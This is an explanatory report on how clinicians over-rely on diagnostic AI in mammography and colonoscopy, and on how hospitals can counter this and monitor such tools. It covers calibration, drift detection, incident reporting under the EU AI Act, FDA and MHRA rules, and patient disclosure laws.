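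Explanations may help other doctors more than they help radiologists. Gaube and colleagues found that internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. These gains were in overall accuracy, which can rise without doctors catching more errors.

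In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane points out that a heatmap shows where the software responded but not why, and can make a wrong result more convincing. He recommends treating the heatmap as a reason to look again. A department that already has heatmaps can do this at no cost, but it should not pay extra for them as a safety feature until it has tested them on cases the product actually got wrong.

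### Confidence scores

Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the software is in each output, for example as a probability. This can help only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the earlier invented example, the tool left 893 mammograms unflagged, 2 of them from women with cancer. Suppose it labels 100 of the 893 as uncertain. A careful second look at those 100 could find both cancers if they are there, but if both are among the other 793, the label directs attention away from them.

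Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, ran an online experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely too much on the AI, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious, but such warnings do not always prevent errors. In the larynx experiment, pathologists still missed cancers on slides where the software had labelled its wrong result as low-confidence.

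Even a score displayed as a probability can be wrong. A department can use past cases to check whether a tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the tool gave 200 results a 90% confidence score, about 180 of them should be correct. If only 150 are, the score makes errors more persuasive, and the department should hide it. A plain "uncertain" label may be safer, since the harm in the experiment came from high scores.

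### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI

Pesapane says that reading a case before seeing the software's answer is the easiest way to guard against anchoring on that answer. His own team's experiment supports this only weakly. Readers followed 33.9% of the wrong suggestions when they had recorded an opinion first and 36.1% when they had not, a difference of four readings in 180.

The comparison may be unfair, though. When the AI came first, the count could include mistakes the reader would have made anyway, but when the reader gave an opinion first, it included only correct opinions that the reader then gave up.

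The experiment also mainly tested whether readers change their minds, but reading first should help most when the software marks nothing. Readers in the eye-tracking study found 71% of the cancers the software missed when they read unaided, and 39% when they read with AI. If they had committed to their unaided reading and then withdrawn a third of their correct findings after seeing the blank result, roughly as often as readers gave way in Milan, they would still have found about 47%. This estimate combines two quite different experiments, so it is only a guess at the size of the gain.

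Recording clinicians' opinions before they see an AI result makes it possible to count how often they change them afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their own ratings beside the AI result and could revise them. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), raising it in 125 and lowering it in 91.

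The changes mostly helped. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the residents rated 72.0% as suspicious before seeing the AI result and 82.3% afterwards. No group did a second reading without AI, so some of this improvement may come from looking twice. The study also measured accuracy against expert opinion rather than biopsy.

Whenever residents changed something, they had to give a reason. The options included "AI highlighted an overlooked finding" and "trust in AI over initial judgment". A department could add the same question to its reading software. A radiologist who often picks the first reason is probably using the tool well, but often picking the second is a warning sign. To record a first opinion, the radiologist only needs to click "recall" or "normal", and the software then locks the answer. If this takes five seconds, it adds about 83 minutes per 1,000 examinations.

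### Choosing a threshold for assisted reading

Lowering the threshold leaves clinicians fewer misses to catch, though it doesn't make them better at catching those that remain. Taib and colleagues conclude that thresholds should account for how much a miss by the software harms the reader's performance. Choosing a threshold from the software's results alone, for example with the Youden index, leaves this effect out.

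The gain depends on what readers do with the additional marks. Let *n* be the number of cancers that the tool flags only at the lower threshold. Let *d* be the share of these that readers find when the tool marks them, and *a* the share they find when it doesn't. The number of additional cancers found is:

gain = *n* × (*d* − *a*)

In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% and reduced specificity from 90% to 80%. For 10,000 women, 100 of them with cancer, the change has these effects:

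1. The tool flags 10 more cancers, so *n* = 10.
2. If readers find 90% of marked cancers and 39% of unmarked ones, they find 10 × (0.90 − 0.39), or about 5 more cancers.
3. The tool also flags 990 more healthy women. If readers recall one in 20 of them because of the mark, about 50 more women have needless tests.
4. If each of these false flags takes up to nine more seconds to read, the additional reading time is at most two and a half hours.

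The programme would therefore make about ten needless recalls for each additional cancer, which many would accept. But the newly flagged cancers have lower scores, and a low score can reassure a reader who was already suspicious. If readers find only 60% of these cancers, the gain falls to about 2, with about 24 needless recalls for each. Flags also become less believable at the lower threshold, where one in 23 is a cancer, compared with one in 13 at the higher threshold.

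Lowering the threshold cannot help detect cancers that the software barely responds to. In the eye-tracking study, the software already marked anything that scored 10 or more out of 100 and still missed some cancers.

If the manufacturer allows more than one setting, a department can run two or three of them on past examinations with known outcomes. Radiologists should then read a sample at each setting, because the department can't work out *d* or *a* from the software's sensitivity and specificity. If the manufacturer offers only one setting, the department can send it the local results and ask for another setting.

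### Warnings and training

In *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested whether warnings about computer prompts reduced over-reliance on them among volunteers searching mammograms. Describing the prompts' drawbacks made no difference in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with explicit instructions reduced over-reliance in the second. A third experiment, with fewer cancers among the images, gave a similar result. The volunteers had no habits of reading mammograms to change, so the effect on radiologists could be smaller.

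A 2023 pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested whether videos about medical AI could stop radiologists from following its wrong suggestions. Some watched a video about the technology's strengths, some about its pitfalls, some about both, and a control group watched none. All then assessed the same 15 mammograms. The videos made little difference, and neither did varying the amount of explanation in a companion experiment.

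A general reminder that AI makes mistakes therefore seems nearly useless. Training on how a particular tool fails is more promising. The second readers who were unusually good at dismissing false marks had learned beforehand how accurate their software was and what errors it typically made. But the researchers did not compare them with uninformed readers, so their success may have had other causes.

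The Ankara experiment suggests that ordinary clinical training also matters, because residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation resisted wrong risk estimates far better than beginners. Those residents were also more senior in other ways, which may explain part of the difference, but a department might still reasonably have residents complete the rotation before they read with AI.

Training could be a monthly half-hour session on the tool's recent errors. Radiologists would first read each case without knowing whether the tool was right, then see its output and the final diagnosis. The session should also include correct results, or staff may learn to reject everything the tool reports. Pesapane suggests writing one line about every disagreement with the tool, and these notes would supply the cases. He also wants residents to practise disagreeing with the AI aloud in meetings. This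 habit is useful when a junior doctor is the only person who has noticed a mistake.

Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions. That is reasonable if they have the time and power to decide differently, but sternly reminding an overloaded radiologist of their responsibility mostly makes it easier to blame them later.

### Protected reading time

Extra time should make clinicians more likely to search unmarked images fully, but the evidence is indirect. Radiologists in the German PRAIM study read examinations tagged as normal about twice as fast as untagged ones, though the tagged images were probably easier. In the tumour-cell experiment, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often.

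A department can estimate the extra reading time in advance. If the software tags 590 of 1,000 examinations as normal, as in PRAIM, raising the reading time for these from 16 to 30 seconds adds 2.3 hours for each reader. That might use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so a manager should decide how long readers will spend on these examinations before counting the savings.

Giving radiologists more time to read does not guarantee that they will search for longer. Pesapane warns that automation bias, unlike tiredness, is invisible to the person who has it, and advises residents to learn to notice when they are reading faster. Viewing software that records reading times can detect this more reliably. The figures should go to a clinical colleague, not to whoever sets the productivity targets. If a radiologist's median time for unflagged images drops from 25 to 12 seconds over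 three months, that colleague should talk to them about it and review some of those images.

### Skill loss and practice without AI

These remedies assume that clinicians can still read images well without the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) raised doubts about this. Endoscopists are the doctors who perform colonoscopies, and their adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancer.

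Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

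*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
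|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole Polish decline. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients from the waiting list. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection lasted. Detection with AI was also lower than before AI arrived, which would fit a change in workload or patients that affected every examination. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

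However, the rate fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers themselves described the study as a way to generate hypotheses in a reply to letters about it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so any harmful effect may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish situation is closer to that of a hospital whose software fails one morning, because the hospital's doctors will be used to having AI.

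A decline within three months, among doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience, looks more like reduced vigilance than forgotten skill. If so, they may need only a clear sign that the software is off and more time for the examination, rather than retraining.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether such practice preserves skill. It is a sensible precaution all the same, since a hospital can switch off a faulty tool safely only if its staff can work without it.

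Switching off AI so that doctors can practice on real patients could leave some polyps undiscovered. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% with it. Practicing on past cases or simulations avoids this problem. For example, radiologists could read a set of old mammograms without AI twice a year, with enough cancers in the set to make the result informative.

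Trainees should not necessarily be kept from using AI, either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed higher-quality colonoscopies, although the study included only six endoscopists.

Audits need large samples. A department would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It can reach that number by combining all its doctors' results, but one doctor's poor quarter is weak evidence of that doctor's skill.

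### The remedies ranked by evidence

The ranking below reflects how well the evidence shows that each remedy reduces uncorrected errors. None of the evidence is strong.

| Rank | Remedy | Best support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, specific warnings and training on known failures | Two controlled experiments with volunteers | Unproven in radiologists; mild warnings did little |
| 2 | Heatmaps | Half as many wrong suggestions followed in Milan | Always tested last, with artificial errors; little benefit in other experiments |
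| 3 | Lower threshold | Readers miss more cancers when the software misses them | The gain is calculated, and false alarms increase |
| 4 | Own opinion first | Slightly fewer wrong suggestions followed in Milan | The two counts measured different things |
| 5 | Confidence scores | Low scores made readers more cautious | High scores reduced accuracy |
| 6 | Protected reading time | Readers spend less time on images tagged as normal | No direct test of longer reading times |
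| 7 | Practice without AI | Lower unaided detection in Poland | No loss found in Norway; the practice itself is untested |

A department need not adopt these measures in this order. Recording a first opinion ranks fourth, but it takes little effort, is unlikely to do harm, and shows how often people change their minds. Heatmaps rank higher but can make a wrong result more persuasive.

Regulators place more weight on explanations than these experiments justify. The FDA's policy on decision support assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely primarily on that recommendation. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians could see that the model was responding to irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but most of the harm remained. The FDA asks for information beyond heatmaps, including a description of the data and a notice of missing inputs, which may work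 better. The AI Act's provision on keeping overseers aware of automation bias has a similar weakness if a provider meets it with a general warning, because that kind of warning failed in Kunar and Watson's first experiment.

A hospital can test a remedy on its own staff. Ten radiologists could each read past cases containing 20 known errors by the tool, 10 with the remedy and 10 without. Half the radiologists would start with the remedy and half without it. This gives 100 chances to catch an error under each condition, roughly enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. Detecting smaller improvements would require more cases or help from another hospital.

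## Monitoring the tool, reporting incidents and stopping use

A test on past cases measures how one version of a tool performs with one group of readers. Once the tool is in use, its software, the scanners, the patients and the readers all change, so the hospital has to keep checking that the test result still holds.

### Duties under the AI Act

From August 2028, EU hospitals will have several duties under Article 26 while they use a diagnostic tool. Osborne Clarke's markup contains the amended text.

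Under Article 26(4), a hospital must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. Although a radiology department cannot choose its patients, it controls which examinations go to the tool. If the instructions exclude women with breast implants, the department needs a filter that keeps their mammograms out.

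Under Article 26(5), the hospital must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass what it learns to the manufacturer. Two situations require more:

- If the hospital has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also suspend use.
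- If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

The Act uses "risk" here as EU product safety law does, to mean possible harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Every tool misses some cancers, so a single miss does not oblige a hospital to stop using the tool. But if the instructions imply that the tool misses 15% of cancers and the hospital finds that it misses 30%, the hospital has good reason to suspend it.

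Article 26(6) requires hospitals to keep the tool's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, because women return after two years in much of Europe and three in the UK, and a missed cancer may be found only then. A hospital should keep the AI output for the whole screening interval plus the time needed to confirm a diagnosis, within the limits of data protection law. The duty covers only logs under the hospital's control. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the contract has to secure access to the logs for the same period.

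### How the AI Act meets device reporting

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, however, Article 73(10) limits these reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Missing far more disease in one ethnic group might be such a breach. The device regulations cover deaths and injuries, and give manufacturers 15 days to report in general, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health.

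It is unclear whether the same limit applies to the hospital's own duty under Article 26(5), which has no exception for devices. A hospital could argue that the authority will learn of a death through the device reporting system anyway. The safer course is to inform both the manufacturer and the authority. This usually adds little work, because the authority that supervises devices under the device rules also does so under the AI Act unless the member state has chosen another.

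Device law also covers some near misses. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must involve actual harm, but under the device regulations it is enough that a malfunction might have led to death or serious harm. If a tool shows one patient's result on another patient's scan and the radiologist notices in time, that may be a serious incident under the device regulations but not under the AI Act. The manufacturer can report it only after hearing of it from the hospital. The device regulations let member states decide whether hospitals must report such events themselves, and Germany, for example, requires them to.

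### Reporting in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, federal medical device reporting rules apply directly to hospitals. A hospital that receives information reasonably suggesting that a device may have caused or contributed to a death must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer by the same deadline, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary for hospitals.

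These rules count user error as a possible contribution, so a hospital cannot leave out a case because the radiologist relied too much on the tool. Whether a late diagnosis is a serious injury is less clear. The rules define a serious injury as one that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment, or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A late diagnosis probably meets this definition if the woman's cancer has spread because of the delay, but probably not if it came three months late and her treatment did not change.

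US breast clinics already collect much of the data they need to monitor an AI tool. Federal mammography standards require each facility to follow up positive mammograms and compare them with pathology results at least once a year. When a facility learns that a woman it examined has breast cancer, it must also review her earlier mammograms. If it adds the AI output to these reviews, it can see which of these cancers the tool missed.

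In Great Britain, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, within 15 days in most cases. Health professionals can voluntarily report suspected problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. NHS organisations in England also record patient safety events in a national database. Under DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health IT, the hospital must still keep its hazard log current after the tool goes live, manage safety incidents and reassess the risks when the system changes.

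HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* sets out the National Commission's proposals for continuous monitoring: regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and a better Yellow Card scheme. Contracts would state which risk controls each side provides, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This could help hospitals a good deal, because a manufacturer, unlike a single hospital, can compare results across all its customers. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, also asked for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns (HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026)).

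### What to record for each case

These duties require a hospital to notice when something is wrong, which it can do only if it stores the right data. The tool's log usually contains the AI output but not what the clinician thought.

| Item | Details to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | Score, marks, threshold, software version, scanner, and whether the analysis failed | Shows exactly what the reader saw |
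| Opinion before seeing it | Recall or normal, with the time | Shows whether the reader would have been right alone |
| Opinion after seeing it | The same choice again, with a reason for any change | Shows the tool's influence |
| Final decision | The outcome of any discussion, and the action taken | Shows what happened to the patient |
| Confirmed diagnosis | Biopsy, follow-up scan or cancer registry entry, with the date | Shows who was right |

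The last item takes the most work, because it is often in another hospital's records. Someone has to request it and link it to the original examination, including for patients with normal results. A department that looks up only the patients it recalled will learn about false alarms but almost nothing about missed cancers.

With all five items, a department can tell what lay behind each wrong AI output. The table uses invented counts for 96 of them.

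| Before seeing the AI | Final decision | Cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | The reader resisted the wrong result |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | The tool misled the reader |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36 | The reader and the tool made the same mistake |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | A second look or a colleague corrected the mistake |

The catch rate is 48 of 96, or 50%. Readers were right in 52 of the 96 cases before they saw the AI result, so the wrong results led to a net loss of only four correct decisions. If readers had not recorded a first opinion, the department would know the 50% rate but not whether the software or the difficulty of the cases caused it. It also could not work out whether the tool finds enough additional disease in other cases to make up for the loss.

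### Reading the override rate

Many departments will start with the override rate, the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject, because viewing software can count it automatically. It depends on the tool's error rate (*e*), the catch rate (*c*) and the share of correct outputs that clinicians wrongly reject (*f*):

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One known figure cannot determine three unknown ones. Two invented departments with the same override rate can therefore be in very different positions.

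| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs that readers overrode | 40 | 40 |
| Correct outputs that readers overrode | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 8% |

Department A has an accurate tool and attentive readers, while readers in Department B accept nearly everything, including 460 wrong results. A manager needs confirmed diagnoses to identify which department needs help, because the override rate alone does not distinguish them.

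A high override rate is equally ambiguous, since readers may be catching many errors or rejecting good advice. Changes over time are easier to interpret. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% in three months and neither the tool nor the patients have changed, the readers' behaviour probably has, and a colleague should review some of their recent cases. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because readers could meet it by rejecting results at random.

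### How many errors a reliable estimate needs

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a department needs about this many wrong AI outputs:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points:

*n* = 3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01 ≈ 96

In the earlier screening example, the tool missed 9 cancers in 10,000 examinations. To collect 96 misses, a programme would need 96 / 0.0009, or about 107,000 examinations. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would need more than five years to reach that number, and the supplier would almost certainly have replaced the software by then. After one year, the hospital would have about 18 misses. If readers had caught 9 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 29% and 71%.

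False alarms accumulate much faster than missed cancers. A tool that wrongly flags 99 mammograms in 1,000 would give the same hospital 96 false alarms in less than three weeks. The rates of missed cancers and false alarms need to be reported separately, because hundreds of false alarms would hide the few missed cancers in a combined figure.

Misses also accumulate faster when the condition is common. If 20% of wrist X-rays in an emergency department show a fracture and the tool misses a tenth of those, two outputs in every 100 are misses. At 100 X-rays a day, the department would reach 96 misses in about seven weeks, after 4,800 X-rays.

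### Alternatives for rare diseases

Hospitals can pool their results. Ten hospitals that each screen 20,000 women a year would reach 107,000 examinations in about six and a half months, although they would still have to wait for the diagnoses. To pool results, hospitals need the same software version, comparable thresholds and a common way of recording opinions. They should also check each hospital's figures separately, since a pooled rate of 50% could come from one hospital at 70% and another at 30%.

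Repeating the hospital's pre-launch test on past cases is quicker, but readers who know they are being tested probably catch more errors than usual. A department could reduce this effect by mixing test cases into the ordinary worklist, as airports do with images of fake weapons in baggage scans. The software would need a reliable way to keep test cases out of real patient records.

The third option is to have a second radiologist read a sample of examinations without seeing the AI output. This works well for fractures but poorly for cancer screening, where a random 5% of 10,000 examinations would contain, on average, fewer than one of the nine cancers the tool missed. Sampling images that scored just below the threshold would probably find more missed cancers, but it could not give an unbiased catch rate for the whole programme.

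In an interview with Hall for *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (2026), Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described a cheaper way to choose the sample. A language model extracts the findings from each radiology report and compares them with the AI output. Radiologists then check some cases where the two agree and some where they disagree, and apply the results to the whole set. Kottler says this is feasible even for private practices.

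An invented example shows how it would work:

1. In 100,000 examinations, the report and the AI agree in 95,000 and disagree in 5,000.
2. Radiologists check 500 of the disagreements and find that the AI was wrong in 300. Across all 5,000, readers therefore corrected about 3,000 wrong outputs.
3. They check 500 of the agreements and find that both the AI and the report were wrong in 5. Across all 95,000, about 950 wrong outputs got through.
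4. The estimated catch rate is 3,000 / 3,950, or 76%.

The third step is the weak point. Five errors in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.3%, and this uncertainty alone means the catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 88%. Departments should spend most of their checking time on cases with no disagreement, even though disagreements naturally draw their attention. The method also depends on the language model reading the reports correctly, so somebody should check a sample of its extractions.

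### Drift after a scanner or software change

A tool's performance can change even if nobody modifies the tool. This is called drift. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems and disease frequency among the causes. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that drift can go unnoticed for months.

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries et al., 2023) describes a test of a commercial AI tool on three years of past mammograms from a UK regional breast screening programme. At the preset threshold, the tool would have recalled almost half of the women. Recalibration on local images reduced this to 13%. The tool's recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, and the researchers had to set a separate threshold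 for each version of the machines' software.

A mammography machine processes the raw signal before displaying the image, for instance by adjusting contrast and sharpness. The AI tool scores the processed image, so an upgrade that makes images slightly sharper for radiologists may also move thousands of scores above or below a fixed threshold.

A department can detect such shifts by counting flags. If the tool normally flags a share *p* of examinations, the number of flags in *n* examinations should nearly always fall within these limits:

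*n* × *p* ± 3 × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

A hospital with 385 screening examinations a week and a usual flag rate of 10.7% should expect about 41 flags a week, with limits of 23 and 59. If the rate tripled, the hospital would see more than 120 flags in the first week. If the rate fell to 6%, it would see about 23, which is at the lower limit, so it might need a second or third week to be sure. Detecting the same problem from confirmed diagnoses would take years.

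Each machine should have its own chart, with monthly counts if the weekly numbers are small. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, points out that a system can stay accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment. A tool could also miss more cancers and raise more false alarms at the same time, so a steady flag rate does not prove that it is safe.

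Many departments also keep a reference set of past images and run it through each new version of the tool. Because the images stay the same, any difference in the scores must come from the tool. This test cannot detect a change in the scanner, because the stored images were produced by the old scanner software. After a scanner upgrade, the department has to test the tool on new images or on stored raw data reprocessed with the new scanner software.

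### When to stop using the tool

The hospital should set its limits before the tool goes live, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends approving the monitoring criteria, incident-reporting route and update procedure in advance. It lists new versions, new devices, changed input data, a different patient population and redesigned workflows as reasons to reassess a tool. Departments can adapt the suggested triggers below.

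| Trigger | Immediate action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| A failed analysis looks like a blank result, or a result appears on the wrong patient | Stop the tool everywhere | The manufacturer explains the fault, and the correction passes a local test |
| The number of flags from one machine goes outside its limits | Stop the tool for that machine unless staff find a harmless cause the same day | Test on new images from that machine, with a new threshold if necessary |
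| New version of the tool or the scanner software | Run the tool in the background, hidden from readers | Scores and flag rates stay within agreed limits |
| Sensitivity on the reference set falls by more than an agreed amount | Stop the new version or return to the old one | The manufacturer corrects the version, or the hospital accepts the lower figure in writing |
| Death or serious harm to which the tool may have contributed | Save the logs, report the event, and stop the tool if the fault could recur | A clinical review finds the cause |
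| Readers catch fewer errors than the safety case assumes | Add a second reader or narrow the tool's use | A repeat test reaches the assumed rate |

If the tool was helping readers find more cancers, stopping it means they will miss cancers in some women and take longer to read examinations. A department should therefore stop using the tool only for the affected part of its work where it can, such as one machine or one type of examination. But it should not wait for certainty before stopping, because a few days without the tool rarely do as much harm as several weeks of systematic misses.

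After stopping the tool, staff need to save the logs before an update overwrites them, find out when the fault began, and reread the affected images. If the hospital in the example noticed after three weeks that the tool was flagging fewer examinations, it would have about 1,155 examinations to review. Staff should start with the examinations the tool did not flag, because these include the cancers it missed.

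### What hospitals do in practice

Most published evidence suggests that monitoring is patchy. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. This goes further than the finding supports, because researchers who describe a deployment may not mention routine oversight. The article does not name the review's authors or journal, so readers cannot easily check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies.

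Larger reviews agree, but more cautiously. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that only a few studies gave direct evidence on live monitoring, and that these were mostly in high-income settings and weighted towards radiology. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, describes governance after deployment as "incompletely specified" and unevenly put into practice. There is also little agreement on how to monitor these tools. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) called the evidence on specific monitoring methods sparse and heterogeneous.

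Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that, in a survey of US hospitals, 61% of those using predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Most of these models were part of patient record systems rather than imaging tools, and some hospitals may have tested them only once.

People who work with these systems see the same gap. HTN reports that 65% of respondents to the UK National Commission's call for evidence wanted more surveillance of devices after sale. In MHRA's announcement of the Commission's report, Haris Shuaib said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib runs Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, so has a commercial interest in the subject but also sees more live systems than most researchers do.

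Hospitals often lack a baseline as well. Lunde (2026), *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list to registered prospective trials. Three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. For most tools, then, a hospital has no trial result to help it judge whether patients are doing worse than expected. It has to record its own results for some months before the tool goes live and use those as the baseline.

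## Informing patients and answering for harm

Monitoring mainly protects future patients. If both the tool and the radiologist missed a woman's cancer last year, she needs to know what happened and may want compensation. She may not know that software analysed her mammogram, because few laws require anyone to tell her.

### The gap in the AI Act

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them. Osborne Clarke's markup shows that this covers only systems "referred to in Annex III", the Act's list of sensitive uses. Most diagnostic tools are instead high-risk because they are medical devices that need outside assessment. A hospital that uses such a tool to read mammograms therefore has no duty under Article 26(11) to tell patients about it.

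Emergency patient triage is in Annex III, so from 2 December 2027 a hospital must tell emergency patients if software helps decide who sees a doctor first. It does not have to tell a woman that only one person read her mammogram, instead of two, because the AI gave it a low score, although that could matter more to her health.

Article 86, on the right to an explanation, has the same limit. A person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision, and the main elements of the decision, if all of these conditions hold:

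- Annex III lists the system.
- The deployer based the decision on the system's output.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A missed cancer could meet the last three conditions, but a mammography tool does not meet the first. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and plan for complaints, but it also excludes tools that are high-risk only as medical devices. The woman could still complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which lets anyone report a suspected breach of the Act, but she would first have to find out that the hospital used AI.

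### What data protection and consent law add

The GDPR requires a hospital to tell patients why it uses their data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. If images go to a supplier's servers, the privacy notice has to cover that, though it need not name each tool.

Patients have stronger rights under Article 22 of the GDPR when a significant decision is based solely on automated processing. They can ask for human intervention, contest the decision and get meaningful information about the logic behind it. For health data, the hospital also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. These rules clearly matter for software that reports normal images without a radiologist, but they normally don't apply when a radiologist reads the images and decides.

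However, a signature may not be enough to keep a decision outside Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a department whose radiologists accept every AI result within seconds may be making automated decisions. Under UK law, a decision now counts as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and accepting every result within seconds may not qualify as such involvement.

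Under the UK Supreme Court's 2015 *Montgomery* judgment, doctors seeking consent to medical care have a separate duty to take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. The courts have not settled how this applies to diagnostic AI. If a radiologist reads the whole image, a tool that adds marks to it probably creates no risk that a doctor must discuss. A patient would have a much stronger argument for disclosure if no person had looked at the image.

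### State disclosure laws in the US

In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 requires a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis to tell the patient, but does not specify how or when. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, also requires a notice, which is due by the day the patient first receives the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. Radiologists seldom meet the patients whose scans they read, so it makes sense for a Texas clinic to put both notices on its intake form.

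California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when generative AI produces a message to a patient that contains clinical information. The message must disclose that AI produced it and explain how to reach a human. Utah has a narrower duty for licensed professions, which applies when a client interacts with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, such as one about health.

| | What triggers the duty | Does it cover a mammogram read with AI marks? |
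|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Yes |
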